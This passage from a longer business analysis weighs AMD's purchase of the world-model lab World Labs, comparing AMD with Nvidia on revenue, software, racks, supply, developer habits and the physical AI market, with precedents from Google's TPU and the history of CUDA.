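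AMD can also be more open with World Labs now that it owns the lab. Nvidia was a shareholder in World Labs, which gave AMD a reason to be careful about discussing chips that were years from release. Now AMD can put a researcher and a chip architect on the same team and let them test a model on a simulated chip before either design is final. AMD could still have shared some of its plans with World Labs as a partner, since it discusses its roadmap with OpenAI, which also buys from other suppliers and designs its own chip.

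Control over research is probably the best argument for ownership. To learn whether 4-bit numbers harm a world model, for example, researchers may have to train the model twice, once with 4-bit numbers and once with longer ones. An independent lab would rather spend the computing time on its next product. AMD could pay for the experiment under a contract, but the most useful questions often come up halfway through a project, after the contract has been written. Economists call such contracts incomplete and point out that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

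By the same reasoning, buying the lab has a drawback. Founders work hard partly because they own the result, and after a sale they own much less of it. World Labs' researchers may also find AMD's questions less interesting than their own. AMD could lose the people it bought the lab for if it uses its control often, but if it rarely does, it will have paid for a right it hardly needs.

Ownership also protects AMD's access to World Labs. If Nvidia had bought the lab, AMD would have received money or Nvidia stock for its stake, but the joint engineering work would probably have ended. Even without a sale, World Labs could have moved most of its work to another company's hardware. The lab wanted more computing power, and its September statement also gave "scaling our reach" as a reason to join a larger company. If World Labs was going to sell to someone, AMD could not have kept the partnership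 by doing nothing.

Keeping World Labs from Nvidia would protect AMD more than it would slow Nvidia down, because Nvidia has Cosmos and its own researchers, and other world-model start-ups remain independent.

A stronger partnership would have given AMD most of the knowledge it said it wanted, at a small fraction of the purchase price. If AMD had paid World Labs $200 million a year for joint research, or nearly $3 million per employee, $8.2 billion would have lasted 41 years. In return, AMD could have asked for early access to models, a say in some experiments and a right to match any offer for the company. It could also have funded several labs and compared their designs, and so learned more about where the field was heading than it can from one lab. However, World Labs might have refused these terms, or accepted them and still sold to a higher bidder.

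### AMD's earlier purchases

AMD has bought several AI companies since 2023. If owning them works as AMD hopes, some of their work should have reached AMD's products by now.

| Company | Date of agreement or announcement | Price | Purpose | Result in a product on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nod.ai | October 2023 | Not disclosed | Compiler software for AI models | No clear public example |
| Silo AI | July 2024 | About $665 million | AI models, software and researchers | Probably software for running models |
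| ZT Systems | August 2024 | $4.9 billion | Design of complete server racks | Helios, developed with Meta |
| MK1 | November 2025 | Not disclosed | Faster inference software | No clear public example |
| MEXT | June 2026 | Not disclosed | Software that stretches a server's memory | Too early |
| Taalas | August 2026 | Not disclosed | Chips specialised for inference | Too early |

ZT Systems is the best example of a purchase that led to a product. AMD had little experience building whole racks, and ZT designed and manufactured them for large data centres. AMD kept the designers and sold the manufacturing business to Sanmina, which now helps to supply Helios. Helios was in production less than two years after AMD agreed to buy ZT. Meta helped develop it as a partner, though, so Helios is evidence for both buying and partnering.

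Silo AI resembles World Labs more closely. It had trained its open language models, Poro and Viking, on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with more than 12,000 AMD GPUs, so it already knew AMD's hardware when AMD bought it. Silo AI had about 300 AI scientists and engineers, according to a business partner quoted by AMD (2024). AMD paid about $2.2 million for each of them, compared with $117 million for each World Labs employee.

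In a July 2026 speed test of its MI350P GPU, AMD ran a language model with a software package labelled "silogenai". Silo AI's model platform was called SiloGen, so the package probably came from that team. If so, buying Silo AI has helped AMD's customers run models on its GPUs. But the package is not evidence that Silo AI's researchers changed the design of a chip, which AMD expects World Labs to do.

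The two purchases from the summer of 2026 are too recent to judge. MEXT's software predicts which data a program will need next, so that a server can use flash storage in place of some of its faster, more expensive memory. AMD (2026) expects this to lower customers' costs but has not reported results. If the method also works for the growing context of an interactive world model, it could help with the memory problem that World Labs has described.

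Taalas has a more direct connection to model research. It etches a model's weights into a chip's wiring, which removes the need to fetch them from memory but ties the chip to that model. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* says Taalas can go from a model to a chip in two months. AMD might one day use the method to build a World Labs model into a chip for robots. AMD would need the finished weights before the model's release, which it could get more easily from its own lab than from a partner. The chip would quickly become obsolete if robotics research keeps changing as fast as it did in 2026.

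### Google, OpenAI and Nvidia as precedents

Google is the clearest case of a company's model research changing its chips. In 2013, its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks recognising their speech would double the demand on Google's data centres. Google designed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip specialised for neural networks, and had it running in data centres 15 months after the project began. Because Google ran the models itself, it knew what the chip had to do and had a guaranteed use for it.

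Google's AI researchers later influenced the numbers that the TPU works with. They found that neural networks need to represent very large and very small numbers but can tolerate rough ones. A new 16-bit format, bfloat16, therefore kept the range of a standard 32-bit number while cutting its precision from 24 binary digits to 8. The area of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so the new circuit could be about nine times smaller:

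(24 ÷ 8)² = 9

Google introduced the format with its second TPU in 2017, and Nvidia and AMD both added it to their data-centre GPUs in 2020. The research gave Google a lead of about three years, and then AMD benefited from it without owning the lab that did it. World Labs' discoveries could spread in the same way, especially if it publishes its models' code.

OpenAI, a model developer, has also designed a chip for its models. It began using GPT-4o in early 2025 to improve the circuits of Jalapeño, its first inference chip. OpenAI estimates that its models' changes reduced the logic area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%, 凤凰网科技 reported. In one case, a model redesigned a multiplier to be about 15% smaller and to finish in one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

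Nvidia also uses AI to design circuits, check them and test new layouts. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, leads about 300 researchers and has said he would like to ask a model for a new GPU and leave it to work for a couple of days, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. The research at Nvidia and on Jalapeño shows how a company's AI work can speed up chip design. Only the Google case closely matches AMD's argument, because Google's researchers used their knowledge of models to change what the chip did.

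The comparison with Google is also limited because Google's own services used its TPUs heavily, so a chip that suited Google's models was useful from the start. World Labs will account for a tiny share of the computation on AMD's GPUs, so AMD can apply the lab's findings to a GPU only if the changes also help, or at least don't harm, the customers who buy most of its GPUs.

### Selling chips to competitors

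Those customers may be less willing to share their plans with AMD now that it owns a model lab. OpenAI tells AMD about its unreleased models, and Li, who runs a research team, reports to the same chief executive who oversees the OpenAI partnership. AMD can give the two groups separate files and staff. But the strictest separation would also stop AMD's engineers from combining what they learn from World Labs and from customers, which is part of the value of owning the lab.

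The conflict is small for now because OpenAI's and Anthropic's main products are language models and agents, while World Labs makes 3D scenes and trains robots. The conflict will grow if Li is right that language models and world models are merging. Meta and the world-model start-ups have more reason to worry today, and AMD would like many of those start-ups to buy its GPUs.

OpenAI also competes with AMD, since it designed Jalapeño for inference, which it also buys AMD's GPUs for. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* described Jalapeño's gains in efficiency and throughput over Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. AMD still let OpenAI's models work on the code for AMD's circuits, and OpenAI published the results five days after AMD completed the World Labs purchase. Most of that work must have taken place earlier, but the two companies clearly can cooperate while competing.

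Nvidia has managed the same conflict for years. It gives away Cosmos and GR00T and still sells GPUs to companies, including some of its partners, that build competing models. Giving models away probably helps, because customers can use Nvidia's research as well as compete with it. World Labs' promise of open models could reassure AMD's customers in the same way.

But Nvidia risks less than AMD does when it annoys its customers, because many of them depend on CUDA and would find it hard to leave. AMD is usually the second supplier, and a lab that distrusts it can buy more from Nvidia or build its own chips. Losing one 6-gigawatt customer would cost AMD far more than World Labs is likely to bring in for years.

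AMD also has to divide its GPUs among more teams. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, most AMD engineers' main complaint is a persistent lack of stable GPU clusters for internal software development. If AMD gives World Labs GPUs that AMD's ROCm engineers need, the purchase could slow development of the software that all AMD customers use.

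## Does World Labs address what holds AMD back against Nvidia?

AMD took in $8.5 billion from data-centre products in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. In roughly the same three months Nvidia took in $107.6 billion, and its data-centre business grew faster than AMD's. Most of the things that keep AMD this far behind have little to do with research on AI models.

### How far behind AMD is

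The table compares AMD's and Nvidia's latest quarters. AMD's figures come from Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026), and its forecast comes from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). Nvidia's figures come from the results it published on 17 November.

| | AMD (July to September) | Nvidia (to 25 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $13.4 billion | $115.8 billion |
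| Data-centre revenue | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Data-centre growth over a year | 97% | 110% |
| Data-centre growth over the previous quarter | 27% | 21% |
| Gross margin (share of revenue left after production costs) | 54% | 74.8% |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $17 billion | $130 billion |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 12.6 times AMD's. Its increase from the previous quarter, about $18.6 billion, was more than twice AMD's entire data-centre revenue.

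AMD had 7.4% of the two companies' combined data-centre revenue, but its share of AI chip sales was smaller because its data-centre revenue includes substantial server CPU sales. If half of that revenue came from GPUs, AMD's share would be under 4%. Counting the chips that Google and others design for themselves would lower that share further.

CPUs also drove much of AMD's growth. Su told analysts that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). If CPUs grew by more than 100% and the data center division by 97%, the rest of the division, mainly Instinct GPUs, must have grown by less than 97%. AMD therefore probably lost a little ground to Nvidia in AI chips over the year, although its GPU sales reached a record.

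Su forecast that AMD's total revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that data centres would supply about 80% of that revenue, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*. If data centres supply a little over 60% of AMD's revenue in 2026, data-centre sales would have to rise to about 2.3 times this year's level. Nvidia forecasts 75% growth for its fiscal year ending in January 2028. If both companies are right, Nvidia's lead in data centres would shrink from 12.6 times to between 9 and 10 times.

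Nvidia made that forecast during a leadership crisis. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief standing in for him, raised the forecast from 70%. The board rehired Huang later that month. When Hinchliffe's colleague asked about the upheaval on stage, Li declined to call it an opening for AMD.

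World Labs played little part in AMD's forecast. In Kovar's account of the earnings call, Su briefly described the lab's work and said when the purchase should close. The call focused mainly on the supply of computing power, the weak PC market and the accounting for customers' warrants, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

### Software

Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a customer gets. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100. The MI300X was 32% faster on paper, at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second against 989 trillion. But on large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training, it was about 14% slower. It reached about 620 trillion operations a second, 47% of its peak, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion, 73% of its peak. SemiAnalysis blamed mainly AMD's software.

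Both chips are now old, and AMD has since gone from ROCm 6 to ROCm 10. Its largest customers can make the software work. Su said they were running their latest models on Helios with "very strong performance", but AMD sells Helios and she gave no numbers.

In a release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia said it won every test in the latest Training and Endpoints rounds of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times computers on standard AI models. MLPerf times the chips, network and software together, so the result doesn't show how much of Nvidia's lead comes from its CUDA software. Companies also choose which tests to enter, so Nvidia may not have faced its strongest rival in every test.

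World Labs can help with software sooner than with anything else. Its researchers will run new models on ROCm every day, and AMD's engineers can fix the faults they find before customers meet them. How much a fix helps depends on how much of the running time it affects:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of running time an operation takes, and *s* is how many times faster engineers make it. Suppose a world model spends 40% of its running time on attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Doubling the speed of that step would make the whole model 1.25 times as fast, because the other operations would take as long as before.

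Language models also use attention, so a better routine for long contexts could help AMD's bigger customers too. But OpenAI and Anthropic already help tune AMD's software for language models, and they have far more engineers and GPUs than World Labs. The lab is more likely to find problems they would miss in video, 3D scenes and robot simulation. Fixing those could noticeably help robotics companies within a year, but it would do much less for the language models that account for most of AMD's large GPU orders.

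ROCm's problems also go beyond a few slow routines. A company switching from Nvidia may depend on hundreds of small programs that somebody has to install, test and keep up to date. About 70 researchers cannot do that work across AMD's whole software stack and still build models.

### Complete racks

Large AI companies now buy whole racks, and Nvidia had a head start in selling them. It has sold racks of 72 linked GPUs since its Blackwell generation, while Helios is AMD's first system of this size. AMD started shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle brought their first Helios racks online. Some of this use may still be experimental; 박 cited a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems.

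Nvidia's new rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, began shipping in the same period to customers such as CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), which is more than AMD's revenue from all its products. Nvidia did not reveal how many racks it had shipped (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), and AMD described its own shipments only as "in volume", so revenue is the best available comparison. By that measure, AMD is well behind.

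Su expected Helios sales to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others began selling the system. An analyst on the call put AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts, about a fifth of what OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have agreed to deploy over several years. These plans depend on factories, electricity, buildings and cooling. Su said AMD already knew which data centres the GPUs would go to.

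World Labs can do almost nothing about that schedule. The lab could test how well Helios runs a world model split across many GPUs, and help with the network software or the design of a later rack. AMD would benefit mostly after the 2027 deployments, when Nvidia will have improved its own systems too.

Nvidia also gets advice from AI labs. It said in its November results that it was continuing to work with Anthropic on design and engineering to optimise future Nvidia architectures for Anthropic's workloads. World Labs may know more than Anthropic about generating 3D scenes, but Anthropic buys much more computing power and can tell Nvidia about programs that will run on many more GPUs. World Labs' advice would have to be unusually good, or concern a market that Nvidia neglects, to give AMD an advantage in design.

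### Chips and memory

AMD designs its GPUs but relies on other companies to make them. It needs wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes the chips. It also needs fast memory, and advanced packaging to join the memory and the processor closely enough to exchange data at high speed. A shortage of any one of these limits how many GPUs AMD can ship, even if customers want more.

An analyst asked Su whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components. Su answered that AMD was working with suppliers on wafers, packaging, memory and other parts, and saw a good opportunity to increase supply. In Kovar's account, she did not put a number on any shortage. If AMD is already selling every GPU it can get made, better software from World Labs may let it charge more for each one but will not let it ship more.

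Nvidia reserves far more of the industry's capacity than AMD does. Its advance commitments to buy components and manufacturing rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). AMD would need almost six years to bring in $390 billion of revenue at the rate it forecasts for the fourth quarter. Suppliers have good reason to expand for a customer that commits this much, while AMD has to compete for the remaining capacity or persuade them to build more.

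Nvidia also has a higher gross margin, so it can absorb more of any rise in memory prices and still make more on each dollar of sales. It expects that margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, while AMD expects about 55%.

World Labs has no factories and no influence over memory makers. Its researchers might find ways to run models with less memory, which would let customers do more with the same GPU. But Nvidia could copy any method the lab published.

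AMD could have sold $8.2 billion of new shares and spent the money on components. That would have been only about 2% of Nvidia's commitments, too little to remove Nvidia's advantage. But it might have helped AMD fill some orders in 2027, before World Labs is likely to affect GPU design.

### Developer habit

Many developers use Nvidia's chips because they learned on them. A student uses Nvidia GPUs at university, where most of the course material uses CUDA, then joins a company whose existing programs also use CUDA. Choosing AMD means learning new tools, which may delay a project. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could strengthen the habit of using Nvidia.

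A popular open model could give some developers a reason to try AMD. Once World Labs releases the weights for Atlas, developers who want to use it could get used to ROCm without setting out to learn it, if the model ran on an AMD GPU after one or two commands and its examples and tests were written for AMD hardware. This is probably the most useful thing World Labs could do to change developers' habits, and AMD could see the first results within months.

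World Labs' models would reach a limited group of developers. Most developers do not make 3D scenes or train robots, and those who already own an Nvidia GPU will probably run Atlas on it. World Labs would have to keep releasing good models for several years before many people thought of AMD as the normal choice, even in World Labs' own field. If AMD made the models run badly on Nvidia's GPUs, it would break the promise of openness and lose much of the audience it wanted.

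AI coding agents may weaken the habit faster. They are suited to converting programs from CUDA because the work is long and detailed, and a test suite can check much of the result. Suppose a company would need two years of savings on GPUs to recover the cost of switching. If agents did three-quarters of the work at little cost, the company would need only six months. AMD is already developing tools for this and will use Claude on ROCm, and it did not need World Labs for either.

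### The market for physical AI today

World Labs looks more useful in physical AI, where its team has direct experience, but that market is small compared with data centres. Nvidia's automotive sales were $2.35 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, the last for which it reported them separately. That was equal to 1.2% of its data-centre sales of $193.7 billion, according to figures in its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

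Nvidia also reported a broader figure of $6 billion for physical AI that year, as The Energy Mag noted, but that was still less than 3% of its revenue. The figure probably includes some data-centre GPUs that customers bought to train cars and robots, so adding it to data-centre revenue would count some sales twice.

Since then the figures have become harder to interpret, because Nvidia now groups robotics and automotive products with PCs, game consoles, workstations and mobile network equipment under Edge Computing, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The group's revenue was $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, up 42% from a year earlier. Automotive products made up 10.6% of the same group's sales in the year to January 2026. If that share has not changed, they brought in about $870 million in the latest quarter, or 0.8% of data-centre revenue.

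Edge Computing is also growing, but its share of Nvidia's revenue is shrinking. It supplied 13% of revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*, and 7% in the latest quarter. Physical AI could be growing quickly inside the group while PCs hold the total back, but it has not yet grown enough for the group to keep pace with data centres.

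AMD's nearest equivalent is its embedded division, which sells chips that go inside other companies' machines. Its revenue was $1.1 billion in the third quarter, up 29%, after growing 19% in the second. AMD attributed the growth to stronger demand in several markets, including factories, vehicles, aircraft and communications equipment. It does not report how much of the division's revenue comes from robots.

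AMD's embedded chips brought in nearly twice as much revenue in that quarter as Nvidia's automotive products averaged per quarter in fiscal 2026. The two businesses sell different things, but the comparison suggests that AMD starts from a much stronger position inside machines than in data centres. The embedded division earned $453 million before interest and tax, or 41% of its revenue, compared with 34% for AMD's data-centre division.

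At that margin, AMD would need about $2 billion in extra embedded sales to earn the $820 million a year that would give it a 10% return on World Labs. That would increase the division's sales by 45%. The division could grow that much in about a year and a half at its current pace, but most of that growth might happen without World Labs. To earn the return from the purchase, AMD has to find another $2 billion of sales that the lab's models and advice make possible.

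The larger numbers for physical AI are all forecasts. Su expects an opportunity worth hundreds of billions of dollars over the next few years, and Sharma, the Counterpoint analyst, thinks it could eventually be worth trillions. Nvidia's physical AI revenue would have to double every year for five years to grow from $6 billion to $192 billion. Su's figure also includes other companies' sales, so the market as a whole could reach that size sooner. S&P Global (2026) was more cautious in January, judging that the cost and power needs of computing made large numbers of robotaxis and robots a longer-term prospect.

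### Whether CUDA's history could repeat itself

A small market can still determine which platform developers adopt, as it did with CUDA. Nvidia introduced CUDA in November 2006, when few people used GPUs for anything but graphics. Before then, programmers often had to write other calculations as drawing commands. CUDA let them use something close to ordinary C code. Its early users included physicists, chemists and oil companies, who bought far fewer GPUs than gamers did.

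In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train a neural network on two Nvidia gaming cards. They entered it in a contest to identify the objects in photographs from Li's ImageNet database. Each program had five guesses per picture. Their network, later known as AlexNet, failed on 15.3% of the pictures, and the runner-up failed on 26.2%. Other researchers copied the method and the hardware, and Nvidia began publishing CUDA routines made for neural networks in 2014.

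In fiscal 2016, about nine years after CUDA's launch, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was only $339 million, less than 7% of the company's total. Ten years later it was more than 570 times as large. Early sales were a poor guide to CUDA's value, so the size of the robotics market in 2026 isn't enough to judge whether AMD was right to buy World Labs.

However, AMD would struggle to reproduce the conditions that helped CUDA succeed early on. CUDA ran on the gaming cards that Nvidia was already selling by the million, so students could start with hardware they had bought for games. AMD's Ryzen PCs might offer a similar starting point if World Labs made models small enough to run on them, but Atlas's interactive demo needs high-end GPUs in a data centre.

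AMD released an early system for general computing on GPUs, Close to Metal, in 2006, and later backed OpenCL, a standard that works on several companies' chips. But neither attracted as many AI researchers as CUDA, for which Nvidia kept adding libraries, tools and teaching material. Even if World Labs builds a good model for roboticists, AMD could still lose them by neglecting the simulator and documentation around it.

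Nvidia also has the early lead in robotics, with years of work on simulators, robot models and small computers that all use CUDA. If early adoption decides the outcome, Nvidia has the advantage unless AMD can win over developers before most of them have chosen. The purchase improves AMD's chances, because roboticists may want World Labs' models whatever hardware they use now. But one successful model would not tie them to AMD the way CUDA tied a generation of researchers to Nvidia.

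Waiting as long as Nvidia did would also be expensive. If the benefits took ten years to begin, AMD would need about $2.1 billion in extra profit every year from 2036 to earn a 10% yearly return on the purchase.

Despite Nvidia's early lead with CUDA, AMD won orders from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic through its GPUs and financial ties. It won them almost twenty years after Nvidia launched CUDA and before it bought World Labs.
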